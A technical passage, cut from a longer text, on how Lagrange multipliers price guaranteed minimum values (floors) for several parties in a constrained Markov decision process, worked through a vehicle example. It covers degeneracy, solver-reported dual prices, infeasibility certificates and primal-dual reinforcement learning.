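C's multiplier falls from 5/4 to 7/8 to 0, although C's floor does not change. When the policy moves from Always Stay to Go and Remain, A loses 10 for every 8 that C gains, so C's multiplier starts at 10/8 = 5/4. The same move gives B 3. Once B's floor binds with a multiplier of 1, B's gain saves A 3 elsewhere, and C's multiplier falls to (10 − 3)/8 = 7/8. Above 3.75, B and D both have a multiplier of 2. The move gives B 3 and D 2, which saves A 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10 elsewhere. This offsets A's entire loss, so C's multiplier is 0.

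The breakpoints also depend on the other floors. If C's floor were 3 instead of 2, D would have more surplus, and the multiplier on B's floor would stay at 1 until that floor reached 4.625.

Multipliers follow the same pattern in other allocation problems. *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026) studies agents who divide a risk, each with a limited capacity. The minimum total cost never rises when an agent's capacity grows, and it is a convex, piecewise linear function of the capacities, with slopes given by the multipliers. In the experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues on preferences over AI responses, the common floor became binding for more annotators as it rose towards the coin-toss level.

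### Separating the price from who pays

A loses 1 when B gains 1, but A isn't the only party that pays. Each extra unit for B moves 1/6 of the mixture from Always Stay to Go and Return. D gets 4 from the former and 1 from the latter, so it loses 1/2. The incidence of a floor is the effect of raising it on every party's value:

| One more unit guaranteed to | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1/2 |
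| C | −7/8 | 0 | +1 | +7/16 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These rates hold only up to the next breakpoint. Raising B's floor by one unit, from 3 to 4, passes the breakpoint at 3.75, so A loses 1.25 and D loses 0.375.

D loses when B's floor rises and gains when C's does, but D's multiplier of 0 shows neither effect. P(b) adds up the parties' values using their base weights, so a floor's multiplier is the sum of everyone's losses and gains from raising that floor, each multiplied by the party's base weight. D's base weight is 0, so its losses and gains add nothing to any floor's multiplier.

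If every party has a positive base weight, the multiplier is a net figure. In the task with equal base weights and a floor for A, an extra unit for A takes 0.3 from B, 0.8 from C and 0.2 from D. The others lose 1.3 in total and A gains 1, so the multiplier is 0.3. Reading 0.3 as the burden on the other parties underestimates that burden by one unit.

The incidence table also shows why B's multiplier doubles from 1 to 2 at 3.75. Beyond that point, each unit B gains would take 1/2 from D, which the designer has to return. With B's value held fixed, the only way to raise D's is to run more of Go and Remain, which takes 7/8 from A for every 7/16 that D gains, or 2 per unit. Returning 1/2 to D therefore takes another 1 from A, on top of the original 1.

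A's total loss from a floor differs from the multiplier times the floor. For B this product is 3, but removing B's floor would raise A's value only from 5.25 to 7.5, a gain of 2.25. Removing only C's floor would raise it to 6, a gain of 0.75. Removing both would raise it to 10, a gain of 4.75, which is more than the two separate gains combined because the guarantees overlap: trips to the Far site serve both B and C. Each guarantee's share of the 4.75 therefore depends on the order in which the designer introduces them. C's floor lowers A's value by 2.5 if it is introduced first and by 0.75 if second, while B's lowers it by 4 if first and by 2.25 if second.

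Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly describe welfare floors by comparing outcomes with and without a party. They show that a floor for one person is equivalent to a requirement on any other person's influence. The protected person would receive some amount if the other took no part, and the other's participation must change that amount by enough to keep it above the floor.

### Computing the table

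The incidence table doesn't require a new optimisation for each floor. The variables that are positive in the best solution, here the four shares and D's surplus, form the optimal basis. As long as it stays the same, the linear programme's five rows are five equations in five unknowns, and raising a floor changes one number on the right-hand side. The effects of an extra unit for B therefore satisfy the same equations with 1 in B's row and 0 in the others:

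½ ΔStay + ΔGo − ½ ΔReturn = 0

ΔReturn + ½ ΔRemain − ½ ΔGo = 0

6 ΔGo + 6 ΔReturn = 1

16 ΔRemain = 0

4 ΔStay + 3 ΔReturn + 12 ΔRemain − ΔSurplus = 0

The solution is −1/6 for Stay, 1/9 for Go, 1/18 for Return, 0 for Remain and −1/2 for D's surplus. Multiplying the changes in the shares by each party's rewards gives B's row of the incidence table. A's entry is 10 × (−1/6) + 12 × 1/18 = −1.

The solution also gives the range of B's floor over which the multiplier stays constant, because no variable in the basis may become negative. As the floor rises, D's surplus of 3/8 falls by 1/2 per unit and reaches zero after a rise of 0.75, while Stay would reach zero only after a rise of 2.25. As the floor falls, Return drops from 1/8 by 1/18 per unit and reaches zero after a fall of 2.25. The multiplier is therefore constant for floors from 0.75 to 3.75. D's floor starts to bind above that range,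 and below it the vehicle stops coming back from the Far site and B's floor becomes slack.

Sensitivity analysis traditionally tracks the optimal value. Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, instead track a chosen quantity in the optimal solution, such as a single variable or a weighted sum of several. A party's value is one such quantity. Istace and colleagues warn that solving the problem at sample points can miss abrupt changes between them, which is a reason to compute ranges from the basis.

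When several solutions are optimal, Istace and colleagues take the lowest value of the chosen quantity among them. A designer can also find the highest, and the two values give the quantity's range across optimal solutions. With base weights of 16, 24, 7 and 16 for A to D, every policy scores 224, so all policies that meet the floors of 3, 2 and 3 are optimal. Among them, A's value ranges from 0 to 5.25 and D's from 3 to 6. An incidence table computed from the first policy the solver returned would therefore be arbitrary.

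Istace and colleagues also prove that the chosen quantity can jump when the coefficients of the objective change, and that accepting solutions within any positive tolerance of the optimum removes the jumps. They write that when the right-hand side changes, the dual variables can jump instead, although their summary table lists the same properties for both cases. The vehicle behaves as their text describes. At 3.75 the dual variables jump from 1, 7/8 and 0 to 2, 0 and 2, while every party's value changes continuously.

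### Elasticities

The unit-free percentages given earlier, 0.57% for B and 0.33% for C, are elasticities. The elasticity of A's best value with respect to floor i is

−λ_i b_i / P(b)

For B this is −1 × 3/5.25. The other entries in the incidence table convert the same way. Raising B's floor by 1% lowers D's value by 0.44%, and raising C's floor by 1% raises D's value by 0.26%.

An elasticity can change while the multiplier stays the same. B's multiplier is 1 both at a floor of 3 and just below 3.75, but the magnitude of B's elasticity for A rises from 0.57 to 0.83 because A's value falls and B's floor rises. The magnitude is 1.67 just above 3.75 and reaches 4 at a floor of 4.8. At a floor of zero, the elasticity is always zero, however much A would lose from the first unit. Elasticities are therefore useful alongside the multipliers but can't replace them.

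### A report the parties can read

A party that wants to check or contest its minimum needs its value, its floor, the price, the range of floors for which the price holds, and the effect on everyone else. For the vehicle:

| Party | Value | Floor | A's loss per extra unit | Floors for which this holds | Price beyond that | Others affected, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.25 | none | – | – | – | – |
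| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 to 3.75 | 2, up to 4.8 | D −1/2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7/8 | 1.14 to 8 | not feasible | D +7/16 |
| D | 3.375 | 3 | 0 | up to 3.375 | 2, up to 6 | none |

Each range applies when the other floors stay fixed. The report should also state the units, the discount factor and the starting point, since the multipliers can depend on all three.

Each row should come with a sentence in plain words. *CLAUSE* (2025) does this for the limits on edges, interaction steps and tokens in a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph. It explains the multiplier on tokens, for example, as the gain in accuracy per additional token. With several parties, the sentence also has to name who loses: "Raising B's minimum by 0.1 would take 0.1 from A and 0.05 from D." D's row needs a warning, because a multiplier of 0 might suggest that D could have more without anyone losing. D's minimum could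 rise to 3.375, but this would only protect what D already receives, and every unit after that would take 2 from A.

### How the policy changes with the floors

A small change in the limits of a constrained MDP may require a large change in the optimal policy. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study when a small change in the policy is enough. Their theorem covers a new policy that changes only the probabilities of actions that an optimal policy already uses. If the new policy still satisfies the slack limits, it is optimal for the problem in which each binding limit equals the value that the new policy produces. The proof can reuse the original multipliers and state values, because complementary slackness depends on which actions the policy uses and not on how often.

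In the first task, raising B's floor from 3 to 3.75 changes the probability of Stay at the Depot from 1/2 to 6/17 and the probability of Return at the Far site from 1/2 to 4/7, without requiring any new actions. Zadorojniy and Shwartz show that, with a single limit, changing one probability in one state is enough to produce optimal policies for a range of limits. For example, in the task with equal base weights and a floor for A, the vehicle randomises only at the Depot. Moving the probability of Stay there from 0 to 1 gives an optimal policy for every floor from 0 to 10, and the multiplier is always 0.3.

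Iyer and Hemachandra (2010), in *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies*, study how optimal randomised policies depend on the constraint limits. They use the results to improve Feinberg and Shwartz's algorithm for finding policies that stop randomising after some step. Sensitivity to the limits matters for such policies because each step uses up part of each requirement and leaves a new problem with different limits.

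Inputs other than the floors can also change. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, give conditions under which the optimal value is continuous in the discount factor. As the discount factor approaches 1, the optimal value and policy approach those for long-run average costs. They also examine small changes in the transition probabilities and immediate costs, which matter when a controller has to estimate both while it runs. According to a 1992 review, the paper's equivalence between the constrained problem and the linear programme assumes a positive recurrent state, one that the process keeps returning to within a finite expected time. The multipliers can jump even where the optimal value is continuous. For example, P(b) has no jump at 3.75, but B's multiplier doubles there.

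### Starting from somewhere else

The best constrained policy depends on where the process starts, and so does the cost of each guarantee. Suppose the vehicle starts at the Far site instead of the Depot. The starting point, like the floors, appears only in the dual's objective, so the state values of 20 and 28 and the multipliers 1, 7/8 and 0 still give a valid limit for A:

½ × 28 − 3 − 1.75 = 9.25

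A policy that chooses Stay with probability 9/10 at the Depot and Return with probability 11/14 at the Far site meets all the floors and reaches this value, so the multipliers have not changed. The coin-tossing policy still meets the floors, but it now gives C 6 and A 5.75. A gets 3.5 less than under the best policy, which equals C's surplus of 4 times the multiplier of 7/8.

The ranges change with the vehicle's starting site. When the vehicle starts at the Far site, bringing it back for A's benefit already gives B 2.625, so a floor of 2.5 for B does not reduce A's value. When it starts at the Depot, the same floor reduces A's value by 1.75. From the Far site, the multiplier on B's floor is 1 for floors between 2.625 and 5.25, the highest that any policy can meet. When the vehicle starts there, D's floor never binds.

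Tercan and Ozay use the same dual argument to bound the optimal value under a new starting distribution without solving the problem again. They compare this bound with a perturbation bound, based on how far a linear programme's solution can move when its right-hand side changes, and with one based on concavity. They tested the bounds on 100 randomly generated CMDPs, each with 100 states, three actions and two constraints. For the starting distributions furthest from the original, the median gap between the bound and the true value was 0.3% for the dual bound, 9.1% for the perturbation bound and 61% for the concavity bound. Unlike the other two methods, the dual argument gives no lower bound.

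Another test used a pendulum that has to be balanced upright, with limits on the energy used and the time spent under water. The policy that was optimal for starting near the top met the limits and came within 0.01 of the best value for only 33 of 100 random starting distributions. A policy optimised for a uniform start did so for 51. Balancing from the top takes little energy, so the first policy could use a lot of energy in states it rarely reached and still meet the limit. It broke the energy limit when the pendulum started in those states. Using the dual limit to identify acceptable starting distributions took 0.03 seconds, compared with about 16 minutes for solving every case. It missed only 7 of the 33.

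Dependence on the starting point can conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that whatever state a process reaches, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from there. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates the principle. The paper considers processes that may settle into different groups of states, and the problem disappears if the limits apply to each sample path. The vehicle example has a similar problem. Under the plan made at the Depot, the vehicle chooses Return with probability 1/2 at the Far site, but a designer who solved the problem again from there, with the same floors, would set that probability to 11/14. A guarantee in expectation therefore has to specify when the expectation starts.

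### Limits that several parties share

A floor names the party it protects. Many limits don't name anyone, and their multipliers give even less information about who pays. Cerulli (2026), in *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, considers an agency that enrols people in a programme to maximise the total gain. It can't spend more than its budget, and it has to enrol at least a given share of the population. A person with expected gain τ and cost c gets a place if

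τ + ν ≥ λ c

where λ is the price of the budget and ν the price of the coverage requirement. If the coverage requirement is slack, ν is 0 and the rule selects people by gain per unit of cost.

For example, suppose three people would each gain 10 at a cost of 4, ten people would each gain 1 at a cost of 1, and the budget is 8. Without a coverage requirement, the agency enrols two people from the first group, for a total gain of 20. If it has to enrol at least five people, it enrols one from the first group and four from the second, and the total falls to 14. The coverage requirement raises the budget multiplier from 2.5 to 3, and its own multiplier is 2. Requiring three more places lowers the total by another 6, an average of 2 per place, but one person loses a gain of 10 while four others gain 1 each.

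These multipliers are calculated as if places were divisible. Cerulli proves that an optimal solution with divisible places splits the places of at most two people. Its total exceeds that of the best whole-person solution by at most twice the largest individual gain or loss, so the difference per person approaches zero as the population grows.

When the parties are separate learners under a shared limit, the designer must also choose how to divide the penalty among them. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each learn their own policy under a common cap, such as buildings on one electricity grid. A penalty proportional to the shared cost reduces each agent's reward. With N agents and a shared multiplier λ, agent i's penalty rate is N λ ρ_i, where the shares ρ_i sum to 1. Equal shares give every agent the ordinary rate λ.

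They prove, for games with concave rewards, convex costs and further regularity conditions, that each choice of positive penalty shares ρ_i leads to a unique equilibrium of a standard type. Total welfare can vary with the shares, although every binding cost stays at its cap. Their proof divides agent i's equilibrium condition by N ρ_i, which is equivalent to weighting its reward by 1/(N ρ_i). An agent's share is therefore the reciprocal of an implicit welfare weight, up to scale.

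Suppose two buildings must together give up 3 units of power. The first loses y²/2 by giving up y units, and the second loses y². If they bear equal shares of the penalty, the first gives up 2 units and the second 1, for a total loss of 3. If the first bears 1/3 of the penalty and the second 2/3, each gives up 1.5 units, which still meets the requirement but raises the total loss to 3.375. Equal shares are best here because each building's loss depends only on its own use, so the equilibrium minimises the unweighted total loss. In problems like this one, unequal shares can reduce that total only if the agents have not reached equilibrium.

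Cao and colleagues developed a method, LiRA, that learns the shares by testing how each allocation affects welfare after a few more training updates. Their four tests gave these results, as means over three training runs, or six for driving, with standard deviations for welfare:

| Task | Welfare, equal shares | Welfare, learned shares | Shared cost, learned shares | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling, 3 buildings | −16,870 ± 3,040 | −14,510 ± 1,660 | 28.73 kWh | 28.76 kWh |
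| Inventory, 400 products | −596.3 ± 5.0 million | −591.4 ± 4.5 million | 21.30 million and 28,680 | 20.35 million and 32,690 |
| Harvesting, 7 agents | 42.7 ± 12.2 | 50.3 ± 2.5 | 36.8 | 68 |
| Driving, 4 cars | 49.7 ± 22.2 | 64.3 ± 20.0 | 0.89 events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 |

Learned shares had the higher mean in every task, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, especially in driving. The theorem assumes a cost close to its cap, which is true only in the cooling task. The inventory system still broke one of its two caps. The harvesting agents used about half of their allowance. At an equilibrium, a slack cap would have a multiplier of zero, so its shares would make no difference.

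The cooling task also shows that the party with the largest share of the penalty is not always the one that loses. In one run that Cao and colleagues examined, the learned shares were 0.395, 0.387 and 0.218. The first building used 37.6 kWh less electricity and its comfort score rose by 4,430. The second used 32.7 kWh less and gained 480, and the third used 18.9 kWh less and lost 30. Under equal shares the first two buildings had been too cold for much of the time, so using less cooling improved their comfort as well as helping the grid. A building that had finished learning would have made that change whatever its share, so the gain probably comes from faster learning and not from a better division of an unavoidable burden.

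Whether the method beats equal shares also depends on its settings. Cao and colleagues varied three settings one at a time in the cooling task, and three of the six variations gave lower mean welfare than equal shares.

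## When the multipliers are not unique or do not exist

Suppose B negotiates its floor up to 3.75 while C's stays at 2 and D's at 3. The best policy is then a mixture of 25% Always Stay, 50% Go and Return and 25% Go and Remain. It gives A 4.5 and every other party exactly its floor. Any sound solver will find this policy, but two such solvers can return different multipliers for it.

All three corners have a positive proportion in the mixture, so they must all have the same weighted sum:

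10 + 4λ_D = 4 + 6λ_B + λ_D = 3λ_B + 8λ_C + 6λ_D

These are two equations in three unknowns. Writing t for D's multiplier, the solutions are

λ_B = 1 + t/2, λ_C = 7/8 − 7t/16, λ_D = t

and all three are non-negative when t is between 0 and 2. Every such t gives a dual value of 4.5, so every one is optimal. At one end the multipliers are 1, 7/8 and 0, and at the other they are 2, 0 and 2. The effective weights are equally undetermined. The same policy maximises a sum in which D counts for nothing and a sum in which C counts for nothing and D counts twice as much as A.

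The price of a floor now depends on the direction in which it moves:

| Party | Floor | A's gain per unit if the floor falls | A's loss per unit if it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3.75 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 7/8 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 2 |

No single dual solution gives every value in the table. The multipliers (1, 7/8, 0) for B, C and D imply that A loses 1 for each unit added to B's floor and nothing when D's floor rises, but A actually loses 2 per unit in both cases. The multipliers (2, 0, 2) are right for B and D, but they wrongly imply that C's floor can rise without any loss to A.

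Several multipliers are valid here because P(b) has a kink at these floors. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* represents each multiplier as a straight line that touches the graph of the optimal value at the chosen limit and never crosses it.

Operations researchers call this condition degeneracy. The example's linear programme has five rows, so its optimal basis has five variables, but only the four shares are positive at these floors. The fifth basic variable is zero and can be either D's surplus or C's. The simplex method moves from corner to corner and stops at the first optimal basis it reaches. If it starts from the solution for a B floor of 3, it will probably return the multipliers from that solution, because they are still optimal. Interior-point methods approach the solution through the inside of the feasible region, and without a final step to find a corner they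 would converge to multipliers of about 1.58, 0.37 and 1.15.

Floors drawn at random would almost never land on a kink, but floors set to protect everyone's current position often will when there are more parties than ways for the policy to vary. Suppose the coin-tossing policy is already in use and the designer promises B, C and D that no change will leave them worse off. The floors become 3, 2 and 3.375, and all of them bind. The policies in the example vary in only two dimensions, so two binding floors determine the best policy and the third leaves the multipliers undetermined. Here t can again be anything from 0 to 2.

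### Parties with identical interests

Suppose a fifth party, B2, has the same rewards as B. B, B2 and D each have a floor of 3, and C has a floor of 2. The floors for B and B2 are the same constraint written twice, so the dual depends only on the sum of their multipliers. That sum must be 1, and any nonnegative split is optimal. Lowering B's floor alone does not increase A's return, because B2's floor still holds the policy in place, while raising it alone reduces A's return by 1 per unit. The multipliers for B and B2 can therefore each range from 0 to 1.

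A simplex solver will usually give B or B2 a multiplier of 1 and the other 0. B and B2 have the same interests and the same guarantee, but one appears to matter as much as A and the other not at all. If B2's rewards were 1% higher with the same floor, B2 would receive 3.03, its floor would be slack, and the multipliers would be exactly 1 for B and 0 for B2. So a small difference in rewards, perhaps no larger than the error in estimating them, can decide which party gets all the weight. The sum of the two multipliers is reliable, and a designer should report it for the pair. Splitting it equally is reasonable, but the designer should say that this is a convention.

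### What solvers print

In *Why are the dual prices different for the same Gurobi LP model?*, a post on the support forum for the commercial solver Gurobi, a user called SJ minimises x + 100y subject to x + y ≥ 1, with neither variable allowed to exceed 1. The optimum is x = 1 and y = 0. Gurobi reported a dual price of 1 for the constraint x + y ≥ 1 when the code declared x first, and 100 when it declared y first. Both are valid. Lowering the right-hand side lowers the objective by 1 per unit, because less x is needed, but raising the right-hand side raises it by 100 per unit, because x is already at its maximum and the extra has to come from y.

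The effect also appears in standard test problems. In *pyoptexplain*, which describes a software library for explaining optimisation results, Fellahi (2026) ran three solvers on AFIRO, a small problem with 27 constraints and 32 variables. HiGHS, Gurobi and CPLEX all found the same optimum, −464.7531. On one constraint, HiGHS and Gurobi reported a multiplier of −2.27 and CPLEX reported 0. On another, only Gurobi reported a nonzero multiplier.

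A single shadow price reported by a solver can mislead badly. *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* (Ho, 2000) gives an example that minimises a cost subject to three minimum requirements. LINDO, a popular package when Ho did the work in 1987, reported prices of 0, 10 and 13.5 (signs omitted). But when Ho raised the first requirement by 0.1 and solved again, the cost rose by 1.8, or 18 per unit, although LINDO had given that requirement a price of 0.

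Specialists have warned for decades that sensitivity analysis from standard software can mislead when the solution is degenerate. Jansen, de Jong and colleagues (1997), in *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming*, described the problems and tried three ways of doing the analysis properly on a large oil refinery model. *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results* (2000) argues that the mathematical output at a degenerate solution doesn't answer the manager's question. Koltai and Tatay (2011), in *A practical approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming under degeneracy*, found that most packages still gave misleading information in such cases.

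A solver can also print a multiplier where none exists. If the designer rules out randomised policies, the problem becomes an integer programme, which has no dual prices of this kind. When Fellahi asked for them anyway, Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source solver SCIP raised an error, while HiGHS returned 0.0. In the vehicle's first task, the floors reduce A's value from 10 to 0 when only deterministic policies are allowed, so a reader who took zeros as the multipliers would wrongly conclude that the floors don't affect A's value.

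### Finding the interval

Ho's paper collects the results needed to find the marginal loss from raising a floor and the marginal gain from lowering it. The loss is the largest value the floor's multiplier takes over all optimal dual solutions, and the gain is the smallest. This is because every dual solution still gives a valid upper bound on the optimal value when a floor moves, and the lowest of these bounds applies. For B's floor, the lowest bound comes from the solution with the largest λ_B after a small rise and the smallest λ_B after a small fall.

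To find these values, a designer can add a constraint that fixes the dual programme's objective at the known optimum, 4.5 here, and then minimise and maximise each multiplier in turn. This takes two extra linear programmes per floor. Ho's shortcut avoids most of them by using the ranges that solvers usually print, which show how far each limit can increase or decrease before the basis changes. If the allowable increase is positive, the printed multiplier is correct for an increase, and likewise for a decrease. Only an allowance of zero needs more work. A solver that reports 1 for B at 3.75 will show an allowable decrease of 3 and an allowable increase of zero, so the 1 is correct only for a decrease.

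The other method is to move the floor and solve again. Raising it to 3.85 gives A a best value of 4.3, and lowering it to 3.65 gives 4.6, so A's value changes at a rate of 2 when the floor rises and 1 when it falls. The step has to be small enough not to cross a kink. At a floor of 3.7 the rate is 1 in both directions, but raising the floor by 0.1 crosses the kink and lowers A's value by 0.15. This suggests a rate of 1.5, although the rate is 1 below the kink and 2 above it.

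The same example shows why a unique multiplier may not be enough. If a floor of 3.7 comes from an estimate, the true figure could easily be 3.8, where the multiplier is 2. Dimény and Koltai (2020), in *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS*, compare three small problems that have the same multiplier, 1.04, at a limit of 14.5, and the same breakpoint at 15. Above 15, the multiplier is 1.00 in one problem and 0.43 in another, and the third problem has no solution. They recommend plotting the optimal value over the whole feasible range of any limit that matters.

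A published report should therefore give D's multiplier as "0 to 2" and not as a single number. The intervals for different parties are linked because one value of t determines all three multipliers. If B's and C's floors rise together by the same small amount, adding the losses in the objective computed for each floor alone gives 2 + 7/8 per unit of increase. The actual loss per unit is the largest value of λ_B + λ_C over the dual solutions, which is 2, because meeting B's higher floor without hurting D already gives C more than its new floor requires.

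Comparisons between weights also need checking across the whole set of optimal multipliers. At these floors, B's multiplier is never below 1 and C's is never above 7/8, so B's is larger in every optimal solution. Whether D's is larger than C's depends on t, so the problem doesn't determine which is larger, whatever software is used to solve it.

### Floors that no policy can meet

B now asks for 5, and no policy can give B 5, C 2 and D 3. Farkas' lemma supplies a reason that people can check, which is more useful than a message saying "infeasible" when they have to decide which demand to change. If B's value has a weight of 5 and D's a weight of 3, the weighted sum is 12 under Always Stay and 33 under both Go and Return and Go and Remain. No policy can therefore exceed 33, but the floors require 5 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 34.

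These weights resemble effective weights, but they mean something different. A's rewards do not appear in the proof, so it holds whatever the designer wants to maximise, and B and D cannot blame the result on favouritism towards A. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 10 and 6 prove the same thing as weights of 5 and 3, whereas a multiplier of 10 instead of 5 would double the loss in the objective from raising a guarantee slightly. And since there is no optimal policy, the weights can't be anyone's reasons for choosing one.

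For negotiators, the useful content is the inequality

5 b_B + 3 b_D ≤ 33

No policy can meet a pair of floors for B and D that violates the inequality. Lowering B's floor to 4.8 or D's to 2⅔ would restore feasibility, as would smaller reductions to both, where each unit taken off D's floor lets B's be 3/5 of a unit higher. C has a weight of zero, so lowering C's floor would not help. The inequality gives this rate of exchange but does not determine how to divide the reduction between B and D.

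Farkas weights aren't unique either, and some sets give weight to a party whose floor isn't needed for the conflict. Weights of 20 for B, 1 for C and 10 for D also prove infeasibility, since no policy's weighted total exceeds 130 and the floors require 132. Someone given only this proof might ask C to compromise, although B's and D's floors conflict without C. Fellahi describes a standard tool for avoiding this, the irreducible inconsistent subsystem, a set of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one were removed. Gurobi and CPLEX can both compute one. Such a set may have more than two members. If three people each demand 40% of a cake, any two demands are compatible but all three are not.

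A designer can also find weights that involve only the parties in conflict by solving one more linear programme, which looks for the largest margin ζ by which some policy can exceed every floor at once:

maximise ζ subject to V_i ≥ b_i + ζ, for every floor

If ζ is positive, some policy exceeds every floor, and if it is negative, no policy can meet them all. With floors of 5, 2 and 3, ζ is −1/8, so lowering every floor by 1/8 would be just enough to make them feasible. The multipliers of this programme are 5/8, 0 and 3/8, the same weights as before, scaled to add up to 1. Lowering every floor by the same amount assumes that their units are comparable, and changing the units would change the suggested reductions.

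Baier and colleagues note that requiring at least one nonzero weight is not a linear condition, but since weights can be scaled freely, it is enough to require that they add up to at least 1. The weights can also come from solving ordinary MDPs. Their 2025 paper adapts an existing algorithm, which tries one set of weights after another, so that it stops and returns a certificate once some weights prove the requirements infeasible. The vehicle's case would take three rounds if each new set of weights ranks the demands above every mixture of the policies found so far. Equal weights for B, C and D lead to Go and Remain, which scores 17 against a demand of 10, so they don't prove infeasibility. That policy gives B too little, so the next round puts all the weight on B and finds Go and Return, which scores 6 against 5. The only remaining weights on B and D alone that rank the demands above both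 policies are close to 5 and 3. With those, the policies score 33 against 34, which proves the demands infeasible.

### At the edge of feasibility

B's price is 2 for every floor from 3.75 up to 4.8, and then the problem has no solution. In a small finite problem, the multiplier gives no warning that the limit is near. At exactly 4.8, though, the set of multipliers changes character. The optimal dual solutions are

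λ_B = 2 + 5s, λ_C = 0, λ_D = 2 + 3s, for every s ≥ 0

The part that grows with s is a multiple of the Farkas weights, 5 for B and 3 for D. No policy can raise 5V_B + 3V_D above 33, and the floors require exactly 33, so adding any positive multiple of these weights leaves the dual's value unchanged. The interval for B's multiplier runs from 2 to infinity. Lowering B's floor still improves the optimal objective by 2 per unit, but raising it at all makes the problem infeasible. For large s, the effective weights of B and D are much larger than A's base weight of 1, and a solver that returned such a solution would be correct.

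In finite problems, this happens exactly when the floors are feasible but no policy exceeds all of them at once, so that ζ is zero. Writing an exact requirement as a floor and a cap always has this effect. If B must receive at least 3 and at most 3, only the difference between the floor's multiplier and the cap's is determined, so if 1 and 0 are valid multipliers, 1,001 and 1,000 are too.

With infinitely many actions, the multiplier can grow without bound before the edge and then cease to exist. Suppose a process has one state, and the action is an angle θ between 0° and 90° that pays A 10 cos θ and B 10 sin θ at every step. If B's floor is b, A's best value is √(100 − b²) and the multiplier is b divided by that value:

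| B's floor | A's best value | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 9.9 | 1.41 | 7.0 |
| 9.99 | 0.45 | 22.3 |
| 10 | 0 | none |

At a floor of 10, only θ = 90° is feasible. For any finite multiplier λ, the angle that maximises V_A + λV_B has tangent λ, so it is always less than 90°. As λ grows, the dual function approaches A's true value of 0 but never reaches it. The duality gap is therefore zero, but no multiplier exists. The feasible policy maximises a weighted sum only if A's weight is zero, whereas the designer gave A a base weight of 1.

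If the designer allows only multiples of 10°, the problem becomes finite and the multiplier near the limit rises no higher than 11.4. With steps of 1°, it reaches at most about 115. A very large multiplier near the limit can therefore depend more on how finely the designer modelled the actions than on the parties.

Slater's condition rules out both the unbounded set and the missing multiplier, and a short argument shows how. Suppose some policy exceeds every floor by at least ζ > 0. Under optimal multipliers, no policy's weighted score, Σ w_i V_i + Σ λ_i (V_i − b_i), can exceed P(b). The policy with room to spare scores at least its own objective plus ζ Σ λ_i. Therefore

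Σ λ_i ≤ (P(b) − that policy's objective) / ζ

With the original floors of 3, 2 and 3, the mixture in proportions 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8 exceeds every floor by at least 3/8 and gives A a value of 4. The multipliers therefore add up to at most (5.25 − 4)/(3/8) = 3⅓, and their actual sum is 1⅞. In the example with angles, the policy θ = 90° exceeds a floor of 9.99 by only 0.01, and the bound is about 45, twice the true multiplier.

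Work on learning algorithms uses bounds of this kind. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds* calls the largest attainable margin the Slater constant, and *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) proves that the largest multiplier is at most a constant divided by ζ(1 − γ), for total discounted returns. Slater's condition is often used both to prove strong duality and to bound the multiplier, but *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) assumes it only for the bound. It proves strong duality for long-run averages without the condition, in finite processes where some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that the process eventually leaves for good. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses such a bound to limit how much reward a learner can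 gain by violating its constraint.

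## Multipliers estimated by reinforcement learning

Every calculation so far has used a table of states, actions and transition probabilities. A designer who trains a neural network by trial and error has no such table and so cannot solve the dual programme. Instead, designers usually estimate the multipliers during training, alongside the policy. These estimates are also called multipliers, but they can be far from the exact values.

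### The primal–dual loop

The loop starts with a guess for each multiplier, often zero, and repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy on the combined reward Σ (w_i + λ_i) r_i, with the multipliers fixed.
2. Run the policy and measure each party's shortfall, b_i − V_i, which is negative if the party has a surplus.
3. Replace each λ_i by max(0, λ_i + η (b_i − V_i)), where η is the step size.

A party below its floor gains weight in the next round, and a party above its floor loses weight until its multiplier reaches zero.

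The loop works because step 3 descends the dual function. For given multipliers, the dual's value is the maximum of Σ w_i V_i + Σ λ_i (V_i − b_i) over all policies, and its slope with respect to λ_i is V_i − b_i under the best policy. Because the dual is convex and the duality gap is zero, the dual's minimum gives the true multipliers. In practice, few algorithms finish step 1 before moving on. Paternain and colleagues describe the common arrangement, in which the policy changes quickly and the multipliers slowly, so that the policy stays close to the best one for the current weights.

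The vehicle's first task, with floors of 3, 2 and 3, shows what the loop does when step 1 is exact. The step size is 0.1 and the multipliers start at zero:

| Round | λ_B | λ_C | λ_D | Best policy for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always Stay |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | Always Stay |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Always Stay |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | Always Stay |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Go and Return |
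| 6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Go and Remain |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | Always Stay |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | Go and Return |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Always Stay |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Go and Remain |
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | Go and Return |
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Always Stay |
| 13 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Go and Return |
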